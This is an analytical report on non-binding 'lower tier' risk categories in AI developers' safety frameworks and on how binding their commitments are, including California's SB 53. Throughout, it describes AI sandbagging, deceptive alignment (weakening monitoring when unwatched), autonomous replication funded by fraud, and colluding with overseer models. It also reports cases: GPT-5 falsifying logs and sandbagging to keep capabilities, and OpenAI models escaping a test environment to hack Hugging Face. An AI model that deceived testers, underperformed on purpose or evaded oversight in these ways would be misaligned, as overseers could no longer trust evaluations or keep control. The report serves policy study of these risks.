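# Non-Binding Risk Categories in AI Safety Frameworks

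## What safety frameworks are and how lower tiers entered them

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which abilities would make a model capable of severe harm and what the company will do when a model has them. These policies cover extreme outcomes, such as mass-casualty weapons, crippling cyberattacks or AI systems that people can no longer control. Developers mostly deal with misinformation, bias and offensive output elsewhere. Anthropic adopted what it calls the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) worked from an outline by ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, and took the idea of graded levels from the US government's biosafety rules for handling dangerous pathogens. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

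### From threshold to decision

The core of a framework is a four-step process. The developer first describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the risk rises enough to call for action. It then tests its models to see how close they are to that threshold. When a model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who gets access, or guarding its weights more closely. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who steals them can remove most of the other safeguards. Finally, someone with authority in the company decides whether the safeguards are enough to release the model. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wanted Google DeepMind to test often enough to have notice before a model reaches a threshold, so that it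 would have time to prepare.

For example, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), a model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic had to run a full test whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute, a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the comparison behind the test, which is between what an attacker with money and up to a year, but no specialist training, could achieve with full access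 to the model and what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023.

If Anthropic could not show that a model fell well short of the threshold, it would act as if the model had crossed it. The required safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), consisted of one set of measures against misuse and another against theft of the model's weights by attackers without state backing. Anthropic could then release the model only with these safeguards in place, and only after a further check that the model did not need stronger ones.

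OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow much the same steps under other names. OpenAI applies the full process to its Tracked Categories, which in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. In version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), each with an alert threshold slightly below it to warn the company. When a model reaches a CCL, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level, and an internal governance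 body must accept it before release.

A developer may take a risk seriously but be unable to say where the threshold lies, how to test for it, or what safeguard would work. It can then leave the risk out of its framework or include it with some of these details missing. Since late 2024, all three companies have included such risks. Each has its own term for the resulting category, so this report uses "lower tier" as a general name.

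### Replication, autonomy, sandbagging and deception

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. The 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy describes the feared outcome as large operations that are hard to shut down, in which systems earn revenue and spend it on running copies of themselves. For example, a model could make money through online fraud, use it to rent servers, copy its weights there, and keep running after its developer has switched off the original.

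Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions towards a harmful result without human direction. For example, an agent given a single instruction might spend days finding a way into a hospital's network, spreading through it and locking the patient records. Such an attack doesn't need a human with the skill and patience to see it through, or accomplices who might back out.

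Sandbagging means performing worse in a test than in real use, so that the test understates what the model can do. Suppose a model could help someone design a pathogen but gives muddled answers in the evaluation. The developer concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it without the extra safeguards. The danger is still the pathogen, but the safeguards are missing because the evaluation, the second step of the chain, failed.

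Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines deceptive alignment as the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. For example, a model working on its developer's code might behave well when it can tell that reviewers are watching, then weaken the monitoring software when they are not. Sandbagging and deceptive alignment both depend on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so they fit awkwardly into frameworks built around capability thresholds.

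### The lower tiers, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's lower tier is the earliest among the three companies. Version 2.0 of its policy, in effect from 15 October 2024, sets full thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that automates AI research, then lists capabilities that "require significant investigation". The only entry on the list is cyber operations, meaning the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks. Anthropic explained that it did not yet know where the threshold should fall or which safeguards should go with it. It also thought stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, since defenders could use the same skills. In the meantime, it would consult specialists, test models either before or after release, and record notable results alongside its Capability Reports, the documents in which it argues that a model is far enough from the thresholds.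 In a footnote, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but explained that it did not understand persuasion well enough to include it in its commitments.

Google DeepMind's first lower tier, the exploratory section in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025), sets thresholds at two levels of "instrumental reasoning" (working out which means would serve a goal). A model at the first level knows enough about its own deployment, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that without further safeguards the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At the second level, the company could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. For the first level, Google DeepMind proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning, but for the second it had only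 a research programme. It gave no opinion on how likely any of this was.

OpenAI introduced its Research Categories on 15 April 2025, six months after Anthropic's list. They are the broadest of these tiers, covering long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI believed these areas could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

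In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a risk that none of the others had placed in a tier of this sort. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe harmful manipulation as the misuse of models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, which could reasonably result in severe harm. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) labels both this level and the misalignment levels, which replaced those for deceptive alignment, "exploratory", but the label carries very different duties in the two cases. A model that reaches the manipulation level goes through the same safety-case review as one that reaches the cyber level, and the company recommends the same security for its weights. The misalignment levels are "for illustration only", and Google DeepMind attached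 no criteria for accepting the risk.

The newest lower tier is Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Level (TCL), introduced in version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. A TCL is a lower threshold for harm that Google DeepMind calls significant but not severe. OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Category is its strict tier. Flynn and colleagues write in an update to their post that the purpose of TCLs is to spot less extreme risks sooner. There are two so far, one for CBRN attacks and one for stealth and situational awareness. Unlike most earlier lower tiers, both have every step of the chain, in a lighter form.

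| Date | Developer and version | Lower tier | Risks in it | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Capabilities that need "significant investigation" | Cyber operations | Testing before or after release; no threshold and no fixed safeguards |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Exploratory section | Deceptive alignment | Two thresholds; automated monitoring for the first, nothing yet for the second |
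| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, updated Preparedness Framework | Research Categories | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological | Work on threat models and tests; no thresholds |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Exploratory levels | Misalignment; harmful manipulation | Misalignment: illustrative thresholds and monitoring. Manipulation: a recommended security level and a safety-case review |
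| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Tracked Capability Levels | CBRN attacks of significant but not severe harm; stealth and situational awareness | Assessment of the remaining risk, safeguards where that risk is unacceptable, review before release; no safety case |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Exploratory level | Harmful manipulation | A higher recommended security level and a safety-case review |

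The same risk can be in different tiers at different companies. In the spring of 2025, cyberattack was the only risk Anthropic listed for investigation, while OpenAI had it among its Tracked Categories and Google DeepMind had two Critical Capability Levels for it. The three companies' models had roughly similar abilities. A risk's tier is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the risk is, since the tier also depends on how much certainty a company wants before it sets a threshold.

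Not all of these tiers have lasted. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had the list, with cyber operations as its only entry, but version 3.4 (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, has neither the list nor any threshold for cyberattack. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and its notes on the smaller revisions since then do not mention removing the list, so the rewrite most likely dropped it. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework was still the newest on the company's *Frontier safety* page in late July 2026.

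People can read a lower-tier entry in three ways. On the commitment reading, a developer that lists a risk must now take some action on it that was previously optional. On the early-warning reading, the entry requires little for now but marks a risk that the developer expects to move into a stricter tier as the evidence and tests improve. On the cosmetic reading, the entry gives the developer an easy answer to critics who say it has ignored the risk, but doesn't affect which models it builds or releases.

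## What makes a framework commitment binding

Which of these readings fits an entry depends first on what the entry obliges the developer to do. Tone is a poor guide, because companies write their strict rules and their loose promises in the same confident prose. Six questions are more useful:

1. What triggers the duty?
2. How does the developer measure the trigger?
3. What must the developer then do?
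4. Who decides whether it has done enough?
5. What must it disclose?
6. How easily can it change the clause?

A clause is more binding when others can more easily show that the developer broke it, and when the developer would lose more by breaking or rewriting it.

### A full example: OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons

The trigger in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help has to go beyond what that person could do with unlimited use of the tools of 2021. Without the fixed year, OpenAI could argue that each new model adds little to what the last one offered. The rule covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and major new agents that only its staff use.

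To check whether a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests on five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It also uses the results as its indicator for chemical weapons. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could extract. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. It doesn't publish these scores in the framework, and it doesn't rely on them alone. The Safety Advisory Group reviews all the evidence and can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

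If the model is High, OpenAI must secure its weights to a set standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model. The security standard is a list of required practices, including multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. The misuse standard is looser, requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. To meet this standard, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable damage, or that only people it trusts have access. It gives examples of suitable safeguards but says they are not a checklist.

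Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the safeguards sections generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". He has a point, since two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a given set of safeguards is sufficient. But the rule still clearly excludes some conduct, such as releasing a High model with no misuse safeguards.

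OpenAI's framework is weaker on the fourth question because its Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The CEO, or someone the CEO names, makes the final decision and can act without consulting the group. The CEO or that designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports on it, and the board can reverse it. Nobody outside the company has a vote, although OpenAI may bring in outside testers and experts.

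For "major deployments", OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing the model. It also has to describe its safeguards if the model is above the High threshold. OpenAI may redact or summarise this information for safety or to protect its intellectual property. Employees can request a summary of the test results and report suspected violations.

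To change the rule, OpenAI needs only a review by its Safety Advisory Group and approval from its leadership, with no notice period. It can also lower its safeguards without changing the text if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer, but it decides for itself whether it has met these conditions.

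In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, after concluding that its unreleased Astra model might already have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

### An invented clause: "we will study risk X"

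Suppose a framework's only commitment on risk X is "we will study risk X". The commitment has no trigger, so it is unclear when the company must start. No test result would change what the company has to do. The framework doesn't specify how much study is required, so an employee who spent an afternoon reading papers about X would arguably have fulfilled the commitment. The company has named nobody to judge whether the work is adequate, and it doesn't have to publish anything.

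A developer could delete the sentence from its framework at the next revision, but it would have little reason to, because it could stop the work and leave the sentence in place without anyone outside the company knowing.

A research promise can be checkable even if it requires no safeguards. An example would be "by 30 June we will publish a test for risk X, written with two outside laboratories, and run it on every model before release". This sets a deadline for a specific public result, so anyone could check on 1 July whether the company had kept its word. OpenAI's Research Categories are more specific than a bare promise to do research but less specific than this example, because they name kinds of work and include periodic internal review but set no deadlines.

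### Four kinds of duty

The third question, about what the developer must do, has four broad answers, and OpenAI's 2025 framework contains all of them.

| Kind of clause | Example from OpenAI's 2025 framework | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect | Have misuse safeguards in place before releasing a model with High biological capability | Releasing the model without them |
| Duty to test | Run the automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment | Deploying an untested model |
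| Duty to research | Develop threat models and evaluations for the Research Categories | Doing no such work |
| Statement of intent | OpenAI "may" seek outside stress tests of safeguards, particularly for models above High | Nothing |

A duty to test changes what happens to a dangerous model only if a bad result requires the company to add safeguards, as it does for biological weapons. Without that requirement, the company can find the danger, record it and release the model anyway.

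A duty to research is further removed from protecting the public. Suppose a company assigns ten people to study sandbagging for a year, and they build the best test available for it. The company has fully kept a real promise, which cost money and produced something useful. But it could release a model that sandbags during the same year, and the public would be no safer for the research. Research entries are real commitments, but they protect the public only if the company uses the results to set a threshold and attaches safeguards to it.

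The verb doesn't always show what kind of duty a commitment creates. OpenAI "will" work with third parties on independent evaluations of its models, but only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". That is closer to a statement of intent than to a duty to test. A single entry can also contain more than one kind of duty. If a model reaches the Critical level for biological weapons, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is about as strong as a duty to protect can be. The same entry commits OpenAI to contributing towards better public policy and pandemic preparedness, which almost any activity would satisfy.

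### The affordance analysis

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) judged the whole document much more harshly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which began in psychology as an account of what an object lets its user do. In their version, an object can allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action, and people can work around all of these except a demand or a refusal. For example, a "keep off the grass" sign discourages people from walking on the grass, while a high locked fence refuses them.

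The researchers took the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories, and marked the ones that OpenAI had chosen to evaluate. They then classified what each of the framework's governance clauses meant for the CEO, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

One analysis of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework found that the framework requests some evaluation in three of 24 risk categories, requests some research in three more, and only allows evaluation in the other 18. It demands evaluation in none, because the CEO controls the staffing and resources for the evaluations and can bypass the Safety Advisory Group. According to the analysis, the framework also encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capability for severe harm and allows the CEO to release more dangerous ones.

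The finding about the CEO is the strongest, since OpenAI wrote the CEO's powers into the text. The finding about Medium capability is much less convincing. It rests on OpenAI's decision to drop the labels "low" and "medium", on the grounds that those levels had played no part in its operations. Without the labels, the framework no longer covers such models, and under the paper's own terms that would normally count as allowing.

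I think the main problem is the finding that the framework demands nothing. Coggins and colleagues support it partly by noting that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every voluntary policy, however strict, so by this reasoning no voluntary policy could demand anything. Their method also assigns the same verb, "requests", to the rule that OpenAI test each covered model for biological capability and to its promise of research on models that go rogue, so the verb doesn't show which clause binds OpenAI more.

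### Wording and practice

Another objection to reading frameworks this closely, including with the six questions, is that companies do things their documents don't require. Coggins and colleagues themselves noted that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for deception, scheming and autonomous capabilities, although its framework didn't call for systematic evaluation of those risks.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives the objection some support. According to Constantin, it paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold, and made a new monitoring system, which takes roughly 20% more computing power, mandatory for its most capable training runs. The system samples every token (the small units of text a model reads and writes) and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The 2025 framework mentions monitoring only in general terms.

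But the wording also seems to have mattered. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it paused work on Astra when it found that the model might be Critical. It confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 and attached stronger safeguards to it. The effect of the threshold is hard to separate from that of an attack in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

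Practice can also be worse than a reader would expect. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running the monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

A company's practice is good evidence of what it is doing now, and the wording of its framework can't provide that evidence alone. But wording gives some protection against the company quietly stopping. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains models during research, tests and monitors them during internal use, and guards against misuse after release. A company can describe its practices accurately and abandon them the next day, but if it has promised to continue them, abandoning them breaks that promise.

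### What SB 53 requires

Until recently, a company that broke its own framework mostly risked its reputation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, changed this in California. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those developers must have a framework if their revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

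The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. A large developer can therefore no longer leave out that last subject, which is close to several of the risks in the lower tiers. But for each subject the law requires only a description of the developer's approach, and it sets no thresholds or safeguards of its own. In the bill's findings, the Legislature gave transparency as the aim and left safety to depend partly on developers taking due care. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to go further and require monitoring of frontier models during training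 and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

SB 53 most fully addresses the last two of the six questions. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and any involvement by outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The developer can make a material change to its framework without anyone's permission. It has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so the change can take effect before the public hears of it.

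The penalties are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, only the Attorney General can seek it, and private citizens cannot sue over noncompliance. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding against the company might hurt it more than the fine.

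Whether a commitment is binding also depends on which document the law applies to. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate text for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the company's framework under California law. When it published the text, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document repeats the Preparedness Framework's High biological threshold almost word for word but leaves out the column of required safeguards. Instead, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which it doesn't define. The more specific promise is therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which the legal duty to comply covers less directly, if at all.

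In principle, a developer could breach the commitment "we will study risk X" under this law if that sentence is in its framework. In practice, the Attorney General would have to show that the company had done nothing that anyone could call study, and a short internal memo might be enough of a defence.

The ban on false statements looks more promising. Suppose the company writes in a system card that it has continued to study X, when nobody has worked on X for a year. The promise to study X was vague, but the claim to have kept it is a statement of fact, and the state could prove it false. The law exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption covers only statements, so good faith is not an automatic defence for failing to follow the framework.

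This arrangement gives companies a reason to write cautiously. The state holds them to their own words, so they take on more legal risk when they make more commitments or word them more precisely.

A vague risk category becomes easier to enforce when the company attaches a precise duty to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out tiers for loss of control, meaning the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It calls most of these tiers "exploratory", so it would be hard to prove that OpenAI had put a model in the wrong one. But the framework also states that OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessments when it launches a model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleging that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments,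 including for loss of control, and had not done so. A court could decide whether OpenAI published an assessment without deciding what the exploratory tiers mean.

The state can also sue without relying on a framework's wording. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta could win the nuisance claim without showing that OpenAI broke a promise, so keeping a framework vague gives a company little protection from that kind of claim.

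## What OpenAI's Research Categories require

Biological and chemical weapons are in OpenAI's strict tier because OpenAI judged that they meet five criteria. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for the list, and a risk has to meet all five to become a Tracked Category:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
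3. Severe: the harm could plausibly be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no practical way to head it off.

A very large harm can fail the fifth criterion. Suppose AI-assisted fraud grew steadily for ten years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be plausible, measurable and severe, but OpenAI could say it fails because banks and governments would have had years to respond.

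If a risk does not meet all the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, OpenAI may make it a Research Category, though it does not have to. It gives two reasons for placing a risk in this tier. Some risks need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards OpenAI relies on against the risks it already tracks.

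Most of the five Research Categories fit easily into one of two groups, though OpenAI doesn't sort them this way. The first group contains risks that are hard to study: OpenAI considers its threat models for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication immature, and it argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The second contains sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which are dangerous because they weaken other protections. Long-range autonomy arguably belongs in both groups, since a model that combined it with hacking skills might evade OpenAI's monitoring.

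Whether a Research Category is likely to become a Tracked Category depends partly on why OpenAI listed it. Better tests could eventually make autonomous replication a Tracked Category. They would do much less for sandbagging, because its harm comes from the dangerous capabilities that tests miss. Even with good tests, sandbagging will fit badly with criteria written for direct harms, and a condition attached to the Tracked Categories would be more useful. If OpenAI never makes sandbagging a Tracked Category, that would be only weak evidence of neglect.

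### Research, summaries and review

OpenAI says it will do further work on every Research Category, partly with outside experts. It will develop the threat model, which describes who or what would cause the harm and how. It will advance the science of measuring the capability and invest in rigorous tests, which it may build itself or with partners. It will also share summaries of its findings publicly "where feasible".

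The main text uses "will" for all three steps. The change log at the back of the framework uses the firmer "we commit", but only for threat models and measurement, not for public summaries. OpenAI may have just shortened the list when it summarised the changes. Public summaries are the promise that outsiders could most easily check, but OpenAI has kept the most discretion over that promise because it decides what is feasible.

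OpenAI will also review the research on each category "periodically" and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group. The group then considers whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change to the company's practices or to the framework, which is how a research finding could become a rule. OpenAI doesn't say how often these reviews happen or how much evidence would be enough. It promises to review the whole framework at least once a year, but it could do that without deciding on any Research Category.

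### The five entries

Each Research Category has a definition and a "potential response".

| Research Category | What it covers | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a series of actions long enough to cause a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | For a model that is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a safeguards report on misalignment. Decide later on safeguard milestones for internal and external use |
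| Sandbagging | The ability and tendency to perform very differently in tests than in real conditions, which makes the tests invalid | Find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging, or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, getting resources and committing crimes that together cause severe harm, with or without instructions | Make it a Tracked Category |
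| Undermining safeguards | The ability and tendency to act against safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with overseeing models or planting flaws in safeguard code | For a model that is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a safeguards case that holds up against the behaviour OpenAI has discovered |
| Nuclear and radiological | Meaningfully helping someone create a radiological threat, or get or speed up a nuclear one, while avoiding detection | Heighten safeguards and consider further action, in consultation with the US government |

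Each response for long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards works as a conditional requirement, in which OpenAI has to take a particular step if it finds a particular problem. But OpenAI describes all of these responses as "potential". It also calls its safeguards for Tracked Categories "guidelines", but elsewhere in the framework it requires a High model to have sufficient safeguards before release. It has no such rule for the Research Categories.

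For the misalignment report in the long-range autonomy entry, OpenAI would have to explain how the model could cause severe harm without a malicious user, how well safeguards would prevent this, and how much risk would remain. It could argue that the model can't carry out tasks on its own, that it has reliably good values, that it follows instructions that rule out harm, that monitoring would catch harmful behavior, or that it lacks the access it would need to cause harm. These arguments would have to cover every plausible way the harm could happen.

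It is unclear which models need such a report. Read literally, the condition covers every model that is High in any Tracked Category, whether or not it can act alone for long periods. But OpenAI's list of safeguards for High biological capability doesn't include a misalignment report, and Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI therefore probably meant the requirement for models that are High and also have long-range autonomy, but it hasn't set a level at which a model counts as having long-range autonomy.

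The entry for undermining safeguards depends on what OpenAI has "discovered". If testers find that a model plants flaws in monitoring code, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would still work. But the entry doesn't require anyone to run the test, and if nobody does, OpenAI won't discover whether the model plants such flaws.

The sandbagging entry has no explicit "if", but OpenAI would need some reason to suspect sandbagging before it adjusted its results. OpenAI already makes a similar adjustment when a model refuses to answer. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63.33% on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a sign of High biological capability. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

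That works because testers can see a refusal. A sandbagging model would give a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake, so testers wouldn't know which answers to correct. The safest upper bound would count every wrong answer as correct, but then every model would get full marks. OpenAI would need either evidence of which answers the model had faked or a training method that made it try its best.

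The response to autonomous replication would be the strongest of the five if OpenAI carried it out, because it would create permanent thresholds and safeguards for all later models. It would do little about the model that prompted it, because OpenAI would have no replication safeguards to apply until it had settled the threat model, set the thresholds, built the tests and chosen the safeguards. If that model were also High in cybersecurity, the cybersecurity safeguards would apply in the meantime.

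The definition of autonomous replication also ends with a confusing clause that limits it to replication "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Read literally, this excludes a model that gets its servers by hacking, because hacking belongs to the cybersecurity category. That would leave out one of the more obvious ways for a model to get computers it hasn't been given. OpenAI may only have wanted to avoid counting the same risk twice.

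For nuclear and radiological threats, OpenAI promises heightened safeguards but doesn't say what they would be, partly because it would have to work with officials and handle classified information. It already trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and tests whether they do. These tests are useful, but they only measure how often a model refuses. The Research Category is about how much the model could help someone who got past the refusals.

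### What the tier leaves out

Judged by the six questions from the previous section, the tier falls short of the Tracked Categories, starting with the trigger. OpenAI's duty to do research applies all the time, regardless of the model. The potential responses depend on a model having the capability, but OpenAI has set no threshold for any of the five categories.

Because the Research Categories have no thresholds, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to measure them either, so OpenAI could release a model without testing it for sandbagging and still comply. The framework's scope also depends on the Tracked Categories, since it applies to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. A jump in a model's ability to copy itself wouldn't alone bring a release under the framework. This gap is small in practice, because OpenAI's examples of covered deployments include every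 frontier model it plans to release.

For its Research Categories, OpenAI must do the research described above. The Safety Advisory Group and the CEO have the same roles here as in the rest of the framework, and can change these entries as easily as any other part.

The disclosure rules for Research Categories are much weaker than those for Tracked Categories. OpenAI promises to publish test results for each Tracked Category with every major deployment, but for Research Categories it promises only the summaries it considers feasible. It also promises to publish any other information about a model's capabilities that was decisive in its decision to release the model, which could include a finding about sandbagging. When OpenAI announced the framework, it said it would keep publishing its "Preparedness findings" with each frontier release, but it didn't say whether these included findings on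 the Research Categories.

OpenAI's conditional promise of independent testing covers only Tracked Categories. For Research Categories, OpenAI will work with outside experts on threat models and tests, but it could do this without letting any of them try an unreleased model.

Stein-Perlman listed the Research Categories under "Noncentral stuff" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The label is fair as a description of OpenAI's duties, because if OpenAI deleted the tier, it would still have to run the same tests before each release and publish the same results.

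### What OpenAI reported, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

The system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models show that it did more than the text required. The first one under the 2025 framework, the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, reported that neither model reached High in any Tracked Category, so the conditions for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards couldn't apply. OpenAI later treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, its first release at that level, and did the same with GPT-5 in August 2025.

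The "Research Category Update" section of OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covers sandbagging and reports tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models. Across 26 evaluations and more than 4,600 samples, GPT-5 acted covertly or deceptively about 4% of the time, compared with 8% for o3. The rate was 28% for a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI made for testing and that rarely refuses requests. Apollo designed the tests to provoke deception, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

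In a test that pressured GPT-5 to falsify a log, the model did so 3.4% of the time when it had a mild goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service. The rate rose to 20.7% when its instructions made the goal its only measure of success.

These rates cover deceptive behaviour in general, so they don't show how often GPT-5 sandbagged. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model would sandbag in some tests to avoid losing capabilities, so that it could better pursue a long-term goal. Apollo Research also found that GPT-5 often reasoned about the purpose of a test. A low rate of deception could therefore mean that the model was honest, or that it had worked out what the testers wanted to see.

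METR studied GPT-5 for three weeks and reached tentative conclusions on several of the Research Categories. It thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers strategically about its capabilities, sabotage AI development or replicate on its own. It also estimated GPT-5's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) at about 2 hours and 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 30 minutes for o3. OpenAI published these findings under AI self-improvement, a Tracked Category, so a reader looking for the result on autonomous replication would have to know to look there.

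METR also pointed out that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed when it got access to the model. A model that can replicate or sabotage research is dangerous inside the company before any customer uses it, and thieves could steal its weights. Adding the Research Categories to OpenAI's pre-release tests would therefore not be enough, because OpenAI would need to test for these risks before or during training. METR also relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, for example that training hadn't given GPT-5 a reason to hide its reasoning.

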